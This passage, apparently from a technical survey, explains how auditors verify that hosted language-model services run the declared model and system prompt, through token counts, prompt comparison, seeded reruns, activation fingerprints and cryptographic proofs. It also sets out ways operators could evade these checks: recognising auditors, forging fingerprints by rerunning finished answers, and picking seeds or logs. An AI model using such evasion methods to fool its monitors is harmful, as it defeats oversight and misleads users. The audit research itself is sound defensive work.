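| A single space | 0 | 0 | 3 | 1 |
| "You are a helpful assistant." | 0 | 1 | 3 | 2 |
| A customer-service prompt of about 50 tokens | 1 | 2 | 4 | 5 |
| Total out of 15 | 1 (7%) | 3 (20%) | 10 (67%) | 8 (53%) |

The samples are small, and the percentages could easily shift with other models. In a further test with six models, the kind of prompt that agent software adds led to two false alarms from AgentProv, four from model equality testing, and six from the rank-based test. API-TAIL has the same problem with prompts outside its pool. One endpoint in that study openly adds its own system prompt, and API-TAIL flagged it in 79% of audits with short answers and 99% with longer ones.

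An auditor who gets a positive result on the mortgage chatbot therefore can't conclude that the bank has replaced model A. The bank may be running model A with an undeclared line in the system prompt, or with different software. The served configuration may differ from the logged one, but the test doesn't identify which part differs.

AgentProv is more useful for that purpose because most prompts leave its result unchanged. If the wording of answers differs from the reference but the choice of tools doesn't, a changed prompt is more likely than a changed model. However, a clean AgentProv result is no evidence that the bank has disclosed its whole prompt, because a hidden instruction such as "Recommend the variable-rate loan" would probably not affect which calendar tool the model prefers.

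### Counting tokens

Many APIs report how many tokens the model read, since customers pay by the token. If the auditor knows the model's tokenizer and official chat template, they can compute the expected count and check whether the API reports more. For example, if the auditor's question comes to 42 tokens in the official format and the API reports 49, something added seven tokens, about enough for a line recommending a particular loan.

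Wang and colleagues ran this check on 75 endpoints available through OpenRouter, a service that gives access to many operators' models. At 44% of them, the token counts deviated from the official template. Some of these counts were too low and others varied from call to call, so the 44% can't be read as the share with hidden prompts. Nine endpoints had a constant surplus, and in five of those it was a single token, too little for a meaningful instruction. The largest surplus was 25 tokens.

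The check is easy to run and needs no statistics when the counts are constant, but the operator reports the counts. A bank that wants to hide a line in its prompt can subtract the line's seven tokens from the count it reports and leave them off the bill. Replacing a declared prompt with another of the same token length leaves the count unchanged. The bank's customers also use a chat window, which normally shows no token count.

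### Comparing prompts through conversation

*Black-Box Forensics for Conversational LLM Agents* (White, Jafari and Berg-Kirkpatrick, 2026) tests whether two chatbots share a system prompt when the auditor has seen neither prompt. A language model plays an ordinary customer and talks to both. A second network, trained on pairs of conversations with known prompts, scores how likely the two transcripts are to come from the same chatbot.

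The team tested the network on five prompts that were not in its training data, always comparing chatbots built on the same model. A randomly chosen pair with the same prompt scored higher than a randomly chosen pair with different prompts 77% of the time. With 50 conversations per chatbot, this rose to 94%, and at one setting the method correctly matched 76% of the pairs with the same prompt and wrongly matched 7% of the pairs with different prompts.

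The method also worked on five airlines' customer-service chatbots after the team removed the airlines' names and randomised the flight details. Using 50 conversations raised the score from 87% to 93%. But nobody outside the airlines knows their prompts or models, so the network may have detected differences in the models or the retrieved documents.

For the mortgage chatbot, the auditor could run the declared prompt on a trusted copy and compare its conversations with the bank's. A single added line would be hard to detect. The prompts in the main test described different roles and styles. In a separate experiment, a classifier trained on conversations from an original prompt and a reworded version told the two apart with nearly 99% accuracy when the reworded version was a short summary, but with less than 80% accuracy when it was a paraphrase.

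### Testing for a known prompt

If the operator has declared a prompt, the auditor can test for that prompt in particular. Kröger and Barkett (2025), in *Don't Change My View*, describe a method called Prompt Detective, which Levin and colleagues had developed to find out whether someone was using a company's prompt without permission. It works as follows:

1. Ask the service a set of questions several times each, and ask a trusted copy with the known prompt the same questions.
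2. Turn each answer into a vector, a list of numbers that represents its meaning.
3. Average the vectors for each system and measure the cosine similarity of the two averages, which is 1 if they point in the same direction.
4. For each question, shuffle the answers between the two systems, and measure the similarity again.
5. Repeat the shuffling many times. If fewer than 5% of the shuffles give a similarity as low as the observed one, conclude that the prompts differ.

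Kröger and Barkett used this test to look for ideological steering. In one experiment, they changed a neutral prompt to make the model believe a conspiracy theory but not mention the belief, then asked it general political questions unrelated to the theory. Across three models, the test detected 185 of 186 changed prompts and wrongly flagged two of 114 unchanged ones. In an experiment based on a real Grok 4 prompt, it detected all 37 changes, with no false alarms in 13 comparisons.

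This is encouraging for the mortgage case, because the auditor would only have to ask about loans, not guess the hidden line. But the test assumes that the model is the same on both sides, so a substituted model could also trigger it. A result above the 5% limit shows only that these questions revealed no difference, and the bank may still be using another prompt.

In July 2025, an auditor could have tried a similar test on Grok by sending the published prompt to xAI's API and comparing the answers with the bot's replies on X. The comparison would have been weak evidence, because xAI ran both services and added its own text before API requests.

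An auditor can monitor a service for changes even without a declared prompt. Kröger and Barkett propose taking a first batch of answers as the baseline and repeating the questions later. *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* (2026), which cites the Grok incidents as a motive, makes monitoring cheaper by using inputs on which the model is almost undecided between possible next tokens, so that a small change in the system can change which token it produces. The paper reports costs one-thirtieth those of the next cheapest black-box method. Monitoring can't expose a line that the bank added before the first batch, because the baseline would already include its effect.

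### What a positive result proves

Every test in this section gives statistical evidence, because different configurations can produce the same answer. The auditor can only compare how probable the whole set of answers is under each explanation. The theorem from DIB-Bench shows that distinguishing them takes more questions as the difference in outputs shrinks.

A positive result is also weaker evidence of cheating when cheating is rare. If ten of 1,000 operators cheat and LLMmap's error rates match those in the controlled test, it would flag nine or ten of the cheats and about 30 of the 990 honest operators, so about three-quarters of those flagged would be innocent. The same result would be far stronger evidence among shadow APIs, where cheating seems to be much more common. Repeated testing also produces more false alarms. An auditor who tests one honest chatbot every day at the 5% level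 can expect about 18 a year unless they correct for the repetition.

An auditor also needs a reference that the suspected operator doesn't control. *KBF* (2026) compares several auditing tools by this requirement. Some use the developer's official API, while LLMmap uses a library of already sampled models. If the model is open, the auditor can run a private copy. If a reseller sells access to a closed model, the auditor can use the developer's API as the reference, as in the shadow API audit. If the developer is the suspect, the auditor can't trust that API either, and Wang and colleagues state that their test can't be used on a closed model without a trusted reference.

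To audit the mortgage chatbot, the auditor needs a copy of model A and must also reproduce the declared system prompt, rate sheet, tools and sampling settings. Otherwise, a difference in any of these may look like model substitution. The log is useful here even if it is false, because the auditor can get the declared configuration from it.

### When the operator recognises the auditor

An operator can pass any of these tests by serving the auditor the genuine model. Cai and colleagues describe how an operator could compare incoming questions with known benchmarks and send the matches to the genuine model. Wang and colleagues trained a small model to imitate a larger one's tool choices, and it passed on test questions it had seen in training but failed on new ones. They recommend that auditors keep some questions private and replace them regularly.

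Zhu and colleagues designed their test with the same danger in mind. It sends each ordinary-looking question only once, whereas model equality testing repeats its questions, which creates a recognisable pattern. But the operator can still see the auditor's account, payment details or network address.

An operator benefits even if it recognises only some of the auditor's questions. Suppose it substitutes the previous Qwen release for 25% of all answers, but recognises four in five of the auditor's questions and answers those with the model it claims to run. The substitute then produces only 5% of the answers in the auditor's sample. For short answers from the outside host, API-TAIL's power with 200 requests would fall from 73% to 9%.

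An auditor could get around this by using conversations that customers have kept, because the bank answered them before anyone chose them for an audit. API-TAIL could run on these old conversations, since it needs only the question, the answer and a copy of the advertised model. Signed receipts like those AEX provides would prevent the bank from replacing the answers before the audit. AgentProv and Prompt Detective are harder to use this way because they need answers to the auditor's own questions.

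Customer records don't help much if the bank alters very few conversations. Suppose it uses the hidden line for one customer in 1,000. A random sample of 200 conversations has an 18% chance of including an altered one, and a single odd answer would not make API-TAIL flag the bank. Substituting so few answers would save the bank very little, but steering a few wealthy borrowers could still be profitable. To show what happened to one of those borrowers, an auditor needs evidence about the specific answer that borrower received.

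## DiFR: recomputing logged outputs on a trusted copy

A model picks each word partly at random, so an outside auditor usually needs many answers to notice a change. Software makes these random choices from a seed, a starting number that fixes all the later ones. If the mortgage bank logs the seed r with each conversation, an auditor who has a copy of model A can rerun a single request with the logged configuration c and test whether

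y = F(x, c, r)

A rerun can expose a false configuration, which a hash check cannot do. The logged configuration and seed produce one answer. If the bank used a different configuration c′ that changed the answer, the rerun's answer will not match the logged one.

Honest runs can differ slightly even with the same seed, so *DiFR* (Karvonen, Reuter and colleagues, 2025) measures how far a logged answer diverges from the rerun. The name is short for "divergence from reference", where the reference is the trusted copy.

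### How Token-DiFR scores an answer

At each step, a language model gives every possible token a number called a logit, and a higher logit means a higher probability. Many serving programs, including the open-source vLLM, then add a random number to each logit and pick the token with the highest total. With ℓᵢ for the logit of token i, T for the temperature and gᵢ for the random number that the seed produces, the total is

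zᵢ = ℓᵢ + T · gᵢ

The random numbers follow the Gumbel distribution, which makes each token win exactly as often as its probability requires.

The auditor feeds the whole logged conversation into the trusted copy, which computes the logits for every position at once. This is three to five times faster than writing the answer token by token. The auditor then adds the random numbers from the seed and finds the copy's own choice, t̂, at each position. If the log has the token t*, its score is

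δ = z(t̂) − z(t*)

The score is zero if the two tokens are the same, small if they differ because of a rounding error in a near-tie, and large if the copy would have picked another token by a wide margin. The copy works from the logged text at every position, so one differing token does not raise the scores of the tokens after it. Karvonen and colleagues cap very large scores, average over many tokens, and set the alarm threshold using honest runs on different types of GPU.

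### An example with three tokens

Suppose the chatbot, sampling at temperature 1, has written "I recommend the" and three tokens could come next. The log lists system prompt 7, but the bank has added the undeclared line "Recommend the variable-rate loan". The numbers are invented.

| Next token | Random number from the seed | Logit under the logged prompt | Total | Logit with the hidden line | Total |
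|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| fixed | 0.5 | 2.0 | **2.5** | 1.0 | 1.5 |
| variable | −0.2 | 1.0 | 0.8 | 3.0 | **2.8** |
| lowest | 0.9 | 0.0 | 0.9 | 0.0 | 0.9 |

The bank's server outputs "variable", and the log records it. The trusted copy, given the logged prompt, outputs "fixed". The score for the logged token is 2.5 − 0.8 = 1.7.

Without the seed, the auditor could learn very little from this word, because an honest chatbot given the logged prompt would write "variable" 24% of the time. With this seed, however, it would have written "fixed" unless rounding errors had shifted the totals by 1.7.

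The model and the hardware determine how rare such an error is. In honest runs of Llama 3.1 8B, about one token in 10,000 scored that high. (Another four or five in 10,000 were tokens the checker's sampling rule had excluded as too unlikely.) An auditor who decided in advance to check the loan recommendation would therefore have strong evidence from a single conversation. But when Qwen3-30B ran on an older type of GPU than the checker's, about one honest token in 1,000 scored above 4, so a score of 1.7 would be much weaker evidence.

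The hidden line does not always affect the score. With another seed, "variable" could be chosen under both prompts, and the score would be zero. The customer would then have received the same recommendation without the hidden line.

### Results for Token-DiFR

The team tested three models with 8 to 30 billion parameters and collected about a million tokens per configuration. They measured detection by AUC, the probability that a batch of tokens from a dishonest operator scores higher than a batch from an honest one. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than chance, and 1 is perfect separation. The table gives the results for Qwen3-30B, the hardest of the three.

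| Undeclared change | 100 tokens | 300 tokens | 1,000 tokens | 10,000 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Different seed | 1.000 | 1.000 | 1.000 | 1.000 |
| 4-bit weights | 0.978 | 0.999 | 1.000 | 1.000 |
| 8-bit cache of earlier tokens | 0.832 | 0.922 | 0.979 | 1.000 |
| Temperature of 1.1 instead of 1.0 | 0.528 | 0.556 | 0.624 | 0.769 |

Token-DiFR thus detects 4-bit weights from a few paragraphs of text. If the auditor only accepts false-alarm rates below 1%, the AUC for 300 tokens drops to 0.977, and the test needs about 1,000 tokens to reach an AUC of 1. The temperature change is hard to detect because the honest runs came from several hardware set-ups, whose differences hide it. When the auditor used the same hardware and software as the operator, a few thousand tokens were enough to detect the change.

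The seed also helps an auditor catch an operator who hides compression simply by lowering the temperature. An auditor without the seed can measure how surprising the logged tokens are on average, which can also reveal 4-bit weights. But Karvonen and colleagues fooled that test by lowering the compressed model's temperature until the average surprise matched the original model's. Token-DiFR, which uses the seed, still detected the compression.

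### Altered prompts and TOPLOC

Karvonen and colleagues did not test an altered prompt. Their closest evidence comes from an audit of five companies that serve Llama 3.1 8B. They requested answers at temperature zero, where the model always picks the most probable token, so no seed is needed. Answers from Groq and SiliconFlow were consistent with the numerical precision each company advertised. The other three companies' answers diverged more. Two of them, Cerebras and DeepInfra, used an older chat template with an older system prompt. The team thinks this explains much of the divergence but did not separate its effect from that of other differences. A dishonest operator could pass this kind of audit by running the advertised configuration only for requests at temperature zero.

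Ong, Di Ferrante and colleagues (2025), in *TOPLOC*, tested altered prompts directly. Their method compares activations, the numbers that pass between a model's layers, instead of the choice of tokens:

1. While the model answers, the operator takes the 128 largest activations from the last layer once every 32 tokens. Rounding errors affect large values least.
2. The operator encodes their positions and values as a polynomial, which takes 258 bytes, and supplies it with the answer.
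3. The checker runs the prompt and the answer through a trusted copy and compares its largest activations with the encoded ones.
4. The checker rejects the answer if more than 38 of the 128 values differ in their exponent, the part of a number that gives its rough size. It also rejects the answer if the remaining digits differ too much.

Honest runs on different GPUs and with different software produced at most 28 exponent mismatches. The table gives the lowest count for each undeclared prompt.

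| Undeclared system prompt | Fewest mismatches out of 128 |
|---|---|
| A paragraph about promoting a brand of vitamins | 95 |
| A sentence about avoiding opinions on homelessness or poverty | 74 |
| "Always praise tacos." | 67 |

The check caught all three prompts every time, even the three-word one. Ong and colleagues warn that minor prompt tweaks are much harder to detect. They added their instructions to ordinary user questions, but the bank would hide one line in a long system prompt, which might change the activations less.

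Activation-DiFR, the second method from Karvonen and colleagues, uses a smaller fingerprint. The operator and the checker each multiply their activations by the same random matrix, which reduces thousands of numbers to a few. The checker then measures the distance between the two results. The method detected 4-bit weights with an AUC above 0.999 from two tokens, and it needed 25% to 75% less data than TOPLOC for the same accuracy.

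Karvonen and colleagues point out that neither fingerprint proves that the model wrote the answer. A match shows only that the model produces those activations when it processes the logged prompt and answer. The bank could generate an answer with its hidden line in the prompt, then run the declared prompt and the finished answer through the same model and submit the fingerprint from that second run. Every value would match. This wouldn't suit an operator that uses a cheaper model to save money, because it would have to run the expensive model too, but a bank that profits from steering borrowers could easily afford it. TOPLOC's perfect record on altered prompts therefore applies only to operators that submit the fingerprint from the run that produced the answer they served. The trick doesn't work against Token-DiFR, because a second run doesn't change which token the seed selects.

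### What a rerun requires

A rerun is good evidence about the served configuration only if all of the following are true:

- The auditor has the weights and knows the sampling rule.
- The log contains every input to the model, including the full system prompt.
- The operator cannot choose the seed after seeing where it leads.
- The logged answer is the one the user received.

Even an honest operator can fail the check if the log omits an input. Cooper, Jeong and colleagues (2026) ran into a similar problem while comparing GPUs in *Accelerating the Mitigation of LLM Inference Nondeterminism Across GPU Architectures*. The chat template for Llama 3.2 inserts the current date into the system prompt, so experiments that ran past midnight gave the model different inputs. This alone made up to 37.6% of answers differ, and the difference looked like a hardware effect. A bank that logged the template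 but not the date would have the same problem, and it could blame any mismatch on whatever the log left out.

The safest log records the exact sequence of tokens the model read, including the date, retrieved documents and tool results. If a filter rewrites the model's answers, the log must also include the original answers. An auditor can then read a bank's hidden line in the log, unless the bank leaves it out, in which case the reruns fail.

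If the bank can choose the seed, it can get the recommendation it wants without a hidden line. In the example, the honest prompt leads to "variable" 24% of the time. The bank could try seeds until the model recommends the variable-rate loan, which takes about four attempts on average, and log the seed that worked. The rerun would then match perfectly. Song lists a similar manipulation among the attacks that FlashProve-Next does not prevent. Finding a seed for an answer that already exists is much harder, because the seed has to reproduce every token. If each of 100 tokens had a probability of 80%, only about one seed in five billion would work.

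Letting the customer's app choose the seed removes this freedom. Karvonen and colleagues ask operators to accept a seed with each request and to publish their sampling rule or adopt a standard one. They have not tested Token-DiFR with speculative decoding, a common technique in which a small model drafts tokens for the large one to accept or reject. To check outputs produced this way, an auditor would also need to know which tokens the large model accepted.

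The bank could also generate two answers, sending the customer the one generated with the hidden line and logging another from the declared configuration. The log would pass every rerun, because each logged answer came from the logged configuration. Only a customer who kept a signed receipt, like those in *AEX*, could prove that the bank had sent something else. The receipt should also cover the seed and a hash of the complete input, so that the bank cannot change either before an audit.

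The auditor can detect altered logs even if few customers send in their receipts. Suppose the bank replaces the logged answer in 100 conversations, and a random 3% of customers send their receipts to the auditor. The chance that at least one receipt contradicts the log is 1 − 0.97¹⁰⁰, or about 95%.

### Committed feature traces

In SVIP, an earlier scheme, the checker requests a fingerprint of the model's activations after the answer arrives. The operator can then answer customers with a cheap model and run the advertised one only to compute fingerprints. *Committed SAE-Feature Traces for Audited-Session Substitution Detection in Hosted LLMs* (Liu, April 2026) proposes making the operator commit to its fingerprints first.

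The fingerprint comes from a sparse autoencoder, an add-on network that translates a model's activations into a few active features out of many thousands. The operator records the 32 strongest features for each token, builds a Merkle tree from these lists, and publishes the root with the answer. After the root is published, the checker picks random positions for the operator to open. The checker compares the opened lists with a public library of 96 probes, which records the features that the advertised model produces on known prompts and how much they normally vary. The checker doesn't have to rerun the model, but someone trustworthy must have run it to build the library.

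Liu tested the check on 17 substitutes for three advertised models with 1.7 to 9 billion parameters. Some substitutes were other models, and some had extra training to imitate the advertised model's features. The check rejected all 17. Liu also tried 11 of them against an SVIP-style check, which accepted them all. Committing to the features added at most 2.1% to the running time when the server handled 32 requests together.

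The evidence is statistical, and Liu did not test models near 70 billion parameters, the size that motivates the paper. The Merkle root also does not prove that the operator computed the features from the text it served. An operator could serve a substitute model's answer, run the advertised model over it and commit to those features. Liu found that this took about 97% as long as honest service, so the operator would save almost no computing time. As with TOPLOC, the lack of savings offers little protection against a hidden prompt, because the bank is not trying to save computing time. None of the 17 tests involved an altered prompt.

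### Nondeterminism in 2026

An auditor needs scores that tolerate small differences because the same input does not always give the same numbers. Computers round after each addition, so the order of additions can affect the result. With three significant digits, (1000 + 4) + 4 gives 1000, but 1000 + (4 + 4) gives 1010. GPUs split long sums into parts, and the split depends on the type of GPU, the software and the batch size (the number of requests the server processes together). Karvonen and colleagues cite an experiment in which one prompt, run 1,000 times at temperature zero, produced 80 different answers.

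In September 2025, Thinking Machines Lab published batch-invariant routines, whose results do not depend on the batch size. With them, 1,000 runs of Qwen3-8B gave identical output. According to *Reproducibility is the New Copyleft* (2026), the routines reduced tokens per second by about 61.5%, and the developers of the serving program SGLang later cut this slowdown to about 34%. *LLM-42* (2026) found that a single request that needed determinism could slow its whole batch by 56%, and suggested that this was why companies mostly kept deterministic modes for debugging and verification.

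*Vosti* (2026) reports that vLLM, SGLang and DeepSeek have since brought modes related to these routines into production software, and DeepSeek describes the overhead for its V4 model as minimal. *CoRun* (2026), however, found that batch-invariant versions of some simple operations took two to six times as long as usual, and that matrix multiplication took up to 36 times as long. It proposes scheduling requests so that results are repeatable while most of the routines remain ordinary ones.

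Batch-invariant routines alone do not make different types of GPU produce the same outputs. Cooper and colleagues ran three models on four benchmarks with three types of Nvidia GPU. Without countermeasures, between 31% and 100% of problems got different answers on at least two of the GPU types. With routines that add numbers in the same order on every GPU, the share was zero in 11 of the 12 combinations of model and benchmark, and 0.08% in the other.

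An auditor may not need special routines. In *Bit-Exact AI Inference Verification Without Performance Tradeoffs*, Cankaya (2026) got bit-for-bit identical results from unmodified vLLM by keeping five things the same: the type of GPU, the weights in their deployed format, the way the model was divided among GPUs, the software versions and the batch size. The first four rarely change while a service runs, and recording the batch size adds one whole number to the log per step. Some routines for integer-compressed weights did not give identical results, because the order of their additions depends on timing. An auditor without the same GPUs could use Cankaya's emulator, which runs on an ordinary processor and reproduced the rounding of four Nvidia GPU types in tests on parts of Qwen3-4B.

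Exact reruns leave no room for the excuse of rounding errors, so one mismatch is enough. If a share p of the records is false, k randomly chosen reruns find at least one of them with probability

1 − (1 − p)ᵏ

Suppose the bank steers one customer in 1,000 and the hidden line changes the answer each time. With 3,200 reruns, the auditor has a 96% chance of finding at least one case.

### Closed models

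Karvonen and colleagues say that outsiders cannot use these methods on a closed model because they don't have its weights. Song adds that customers also lack the complete input and the seed. A developer will not give its weights to every customer, so a party both sides trust, such as a regulator or an audit firm, would have to keep the copy. That party would also see the private system prompt and the customers' questions.

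*Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration* describes a similar arrangement for protecting a company against an intruder who controls the servers that answer users. A separate verification server, isolated from those servers, replays their traffic. It can run slower and more secure software because no user is waiting for it. If the company itself is the suspect, somebody else has to control the verification server.

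The auditor must also know that the copy is the advertised model. A company that deposited a cheaper model with the regulator and served it to customers would pass every rerun. To prevent this, the regulator could compare the hash of the deposited weights with the hash of the model used in the company's published safety tests, if an independent tester had recorded that second hash.

*Trusting What You Cannot See* (2026) avoids handing the weights to an outside party. The operator sends the customer hashes of the model's internal states at several points between layers, and can later use a trusted execution environment to rerun the part the customer selects. Liu puts the overhead at 14% to 83%. *IMMACULATE* (2026) also keeps the weights private, using cryptographic proofs that a committed model produced the outputs for randomly chosen requests.

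## IMMACULATE: proving that a committed model produced the output

An auditor who reruns a request needs the model's weights, which the developer of a closed model will rarely hand over. With verifiable computation, the operator runs the model and attaches a proof that a committed model produced the answer. Anyone can check the proof without seeing the weights or repeating the calculation.

### The statement that the operator proves

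The operator first publishes a commitment to its weights W, com = Commit(W; ρ). Write F(W, x, r) for the answer that a fixed, public program computes from the weights, an input x and a random seed r. With each answer y, the operator proves this statement:

I know W and ρ such that com = Commit(W; ρ) and y = F(W, x, r).

The customer knows com, x, y and r, while W and ρ stay secret. An operator that ran the committed model can always produce a valid proof. If the statement is false, the chance of producing a proof that passes is negligible, a property called soundness. In a zero-knowledge proof, the customer also learns nothing about W except that the statement is true.

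*Infrastructure for Verifiable AI* (Xia, Xu and Wang, 2026) explains how an operator builds such a proof. The operator rewrites the model's calculation as equations between whole numbers modulo a prime, commits to the intermediate values, and proves that they satisfy the equations. Some functions, such as exponentials, are awkward to write as equations, so the operator instead proves that each input-output pair appears in a fixed table.

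Most of the work in a language model is matrix multiplication, and each entry of a matrix product is a long sum. With the sumcheck protocol, a checker can verify such a sum without adding up its terms. Take the terms 3, 5, 2 and 4, which add up to 14. The formula g(a, b) = 3 − a + 2b gives these four terms when a and b are each 0 or 1. Suppose a dishonest operator claims that the sum is 15:

1. The checker asks for the sum over b alone, as a formula in a. The true formula is 8 − 2a, and its values at 0 and 1 add up to 14. The operator needs values that add up to 15, so it sends 8 − a.
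2. The checker picks a random a, say 10. The operator's formula gives −2, but the true value is −12.
3. The operator now has to defend −2 with a formula in b. The true one is −7 + 2b, and the operator sends −2 + 2b, whose values at 0 and 1 add up to −2.
4. The checker picks a random b, say 7. The operator's formula gives 12. The checker uses the committed data to find g(10, 7) = 7, and rejects the proof.

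The false formula 8 − a agrees with the true one only at a = 0, so it passes the first round only if the checker picks 0. Real systems choose from an enormous range of numbers, and one system from 2026 uses about 2¹²⁴. Each round halves the number of terms, so a sum of a billion terms takes 30 rounds. In practice, the operator usually replaces the checker's random choices with a hash of the earlier messages and can then produce the proof alone.

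### What full proofs cost in 2026

zkLLM, published in 2024, was an early system for proving large language models. According to Xia and colleagues, it took 803 seconds to prove one pass of a 13-billion-parameter model over 2,048 tokens. A later test in *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (2026) put it at 388 seconds for a 7-billion-parameter Llama model, with 2.4 seconds to check the proof.

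Proving is slow partly because AI chips are built for 8-bit and 16-bit arithmetic, while proofs use numbers of 31 to about 256 bits. The prover also has to account for every intermediate value, and together those values take up far more memory than the model.

Two systems from November 2026 are much faster. *Sable* (Solberg, 2026) describes one that proves a whole reply from an open model with 32 billion parameters on a single graphics processor. *Progress on provable inference for large language models* (Anthropic, 2026) presents the other, FlashProve, which Anthropic's researchers built with colleagues at EPFL, MIT and StarkWare. They tested it on Llama 4 Maverick, an open model that uses about 17 billion of its 400 billion parameters for each token. The only earlier proof of that model took 14.3 hours for 1,000 tokens, according to *Anthropic’s FlashProve can prove which AI model really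 answered you* (Constantin, 2026). The table also uses figures from *Anthropic open-sources FlashProve, its provable inference prototype for MoE models* (Pogorelec, 2026).

| | Sable | FlashProve |
|---|---|---|
| Model | Qwen2.5-32B | Llama 4 Maverick |
| Tokens covered by one proof | 4,096 | 1,024 |
| Proving speed on one GPU | 92.5 seconds per proof | About 110 tokens per second |
| Cost relative to running the model | 41 to 50 times | 72 to 94 times |
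| Size of one proof | 135 MiB | 19 MB |
| Time to check a proof | 19 seconds on one processor core | 17 seconds on 24 threads |
| Hides the weights | No | Yes |

The relative overheads use different baselines, because Solberg compares Sable with his own serving software and Anthropic's team compares FlashProve with vLLM. A Sable proof for a 4,096-token request costs about 6.4 cents. FlashProve also needs 39 minutes to commit to the weights, but one commitment covers roughly 16 million requests.

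Both systems prove the calculation of a version of the model that uses only whole numbers, rather than the floating-point calculation that companies normally run, so the operator would have to serve that version. For Qwen2.5-32B, the whole-number version's most probable next token matches the 16-bit model's at 86.3% of positions. The loss in quality may be smaller than this suggests, since the whole-number versions of two Qwen3 models scored within 1.7 points of the originals on two standard tests.

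The two systems also prove different things. Sable covers every generated token, the stopping rule and the random choices. By default, a FlashProve proof checks only one token, the most probable continuation of the text before it, and does not check random sampling. This description comes from Solberg, who developed the competing system. Anthropic calls FlashProve intermediate progress. Pogorelec reports that the FlashProve team does not promise that the paper, the formally verified protocol and the running code all match.

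Sable's lack of secrecy restricts it to open models. Solberg estimates that a closed model's weights would leak after about 20,000 such proofs.

### How IMMACULATE samples answers

At 40 to 90 times the normal cost, no operator is likely to prove every answer. In *IMMACULATE*, Yanpei Guo and colleagues propose proving only a few random ones. The operator can't tell in advance which answers an auditor will pick, so it has to be ready to prove any of them:

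1. Before the service starts, the operator publishes a hash of the model at full precision.
2. It answers requests in the usual way, with ordinary 16-bit arithmetic. At every step, it logs the logits from which it chose a token.
3. With each answer, it sends a hash of the seed and the logged logits, and the number of tokens it is billing for.
4. The auditor asks questions like any other customer. Only after the answer and the hash have arrived does the auditor reveal who is asking and demand a proof.
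5. The operator proves that the committed logits and seed lead to that answer and that the token count is right. It also proves how far the logged logits are from those of the full-precision model.

The operator sends the hash before it knows about the audit, so it can't replace the log afterwards. To save space, it can log only the leading candidates at each step, which takes about a kilobyte per token. It can delete the log if nobody demands a proof by a deadline.

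An honest operator's logits differ slightly from the full-precision ones because of rounding. To measure the difference, the proof runs the full-precision model on the tokens of the actual answer, as Token-DiFR does. At each step, it computes the total variation distance between the two sets of token probabilities, the measure that Su and colleagues used for whole replies. These distances form the logit distance distribution.

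The auditor looks at the large distances:

p(t₁) = (steps with a distance above t₁) / (all steps)

An answer counts as suspicious if p(t₁) exceeds a second threshold, t₂. To set the thresholds, the operator runs the genuine model and a compressed version on the same questions inside a trusted execution environment. The auditor then chooses the pair of thresholds with the fewest expected false alarms among those that flag at least 5% of the compressed model's answers.

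The team tested four models on questions about mathematics and general knowledge. The dishonest operators either used 8-bit arithmetic instead of 16-bit or substituted a smaller model (Llama 3 8B for Llama 3 70B, and Qwen3-14B for Qwen3-32B).

| Advertised model | Steps above 0.1, honest | Steps above 0.1, 8-bit | Steps above 0.1, smaller model | 8-bit answers flagged | Smaller model's answers flagged |
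|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 70B | 0.017% | 1.7% | 11% | 5–10% | 42–99% |
| Qwen3-32B | 0.17% | 4.8% | 28% | 1–4% | 96–97% |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 0.074% | 5.5% | not tested | 2–5% | not tested |
| DeepSeek-V2-Lite | 0.007% | 1.6% | not tested | 3–10% | not tested |

The rule misses most 8-bit answers because the team set it to avoid false alarms. It flagged none of the honest answers, but the team tested only a few thousand. They extrapolated the stated false-alarm rate, below one in 100,000, from the largest distances they saw.

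Logging and committing reduced the number of tokens per second by 0.3% to 1.0%. The paper's advertised overhead of about 1% excludes generating the proofs, which took 400 to 900 times as long as answering the request. If the auditor checks one request in 100,000, even proofs that take 900 times as long add only 0.9% to the total running time.

In the experiments, these proofs relied on trusted hardware rather than cryptography. The full-precision model ran inside a trusted execution environment on an ordinary processor, and the hardware attested to the result. The method avoids trusted hardware only on the GPUs that serve customers, although the paper's summary describes it as working without trusted hardware. The design would also accept a zero-knowledge proof. FlashProve's overhead of 72 to 94 times suggests that this is becoming practical, although someone would have to adapt FlashProve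 to prove the distances.

### How many audits are enough

Let α be the share of requests on which the operator cheats, and d the chance that an audit of such a request exposes it. As with random reruns of a log, the chance that N independent audits all fail to expose the operator is (1 − αd)ᴺ. To keep this probability at or below η, the auditor needs

N = log(η) / log(1 − αd)

The team's example has an operator that cheats on 10% of requests and an audit that exposes 1% of those. For 95% confidence, η is 0.05:

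N = log(0.05) / log(1 − 0.1 × 0.01) ≈ 3,000

The total number of customers does not appear in the formula, so 3,000 audits are as informative for a service with a billion requests a day as for one with a million. The share of altered requests matters a great deal:

| Requests altered | Audits needed if each detects 1% | Audits needed if each detects 100% |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10 | 3,000 | 29 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 300,000 | 3,000 |
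| 1 in 100,000 | 30 million | 300,000 |

At 6.4 cents each, 300,000 Sable proofs would cost about $19,000. A regulator could afford this once for a large bank, but probably not every week for every chatbot.

The formula applies if one suspicious answer is enough to reject the operator. IMMACULATE uses a more lenient rule that allows three suspicious answers in 3,000 daily audits, which keeps the risk of rejecting an honest operator below one in ten million. Under this rule, an operator that cheats on 10% of requests has about a 35% chance of being caught on any one day, but its chance of escaping detection every day for a month is about two in a million.

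The auditor also has to stay unrecognised. It reveals itself at the end of each audit, so it will probably need a new account for the next one.

A customer who suspects a particular answer can demand a proof of it instead of relying on random audits, because every answer comes with a commitment. The customer must ask before the operator deletes the log. With an exact proof like Sable's, a single check would show whether the committed model and the stated input produced the answer.

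### Whether a hidden prompt fits the threat model

*IMMACULATE* assumes that the operator cheats to save computing costs or to overcharge, and does so on at least 10% of requests. It excludes attacks that increase computing costs. A hidden prompt that serves political or commercial ends falls outside these assumptions. The mortgage bank's extra line slightly raises its computing costs, and the bank profits from the loans. The line may also change few answers. Grok's February instruction about Musk and Trump could have been in the prompt for every request, but it would have mattered only for the few questions about them.

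The logit distances could still expose a hidden line if the proof uses the declared prompt as input. In the three-token example from the section on recomputation, the line raised the probability of "variable" from 24% to 84%, a distance of 0.60, which is far more than rounding normally causes.

The team's rule would probably miss it, though. If the line has such an effect at three steps of a 200-token answer, 1.5% of the steps are above 0.1. Answers from 8-bit Llama average 1.7%, and more than 90% of them pass the rule. A rule for detecting steering should instead flag any answer with at least one step above 0.3. Honest runs of Llama 3 70B exceeded 0.3 at about two steps in a million, so this rule would wrongly flag about one 200-token answer in 2,600.

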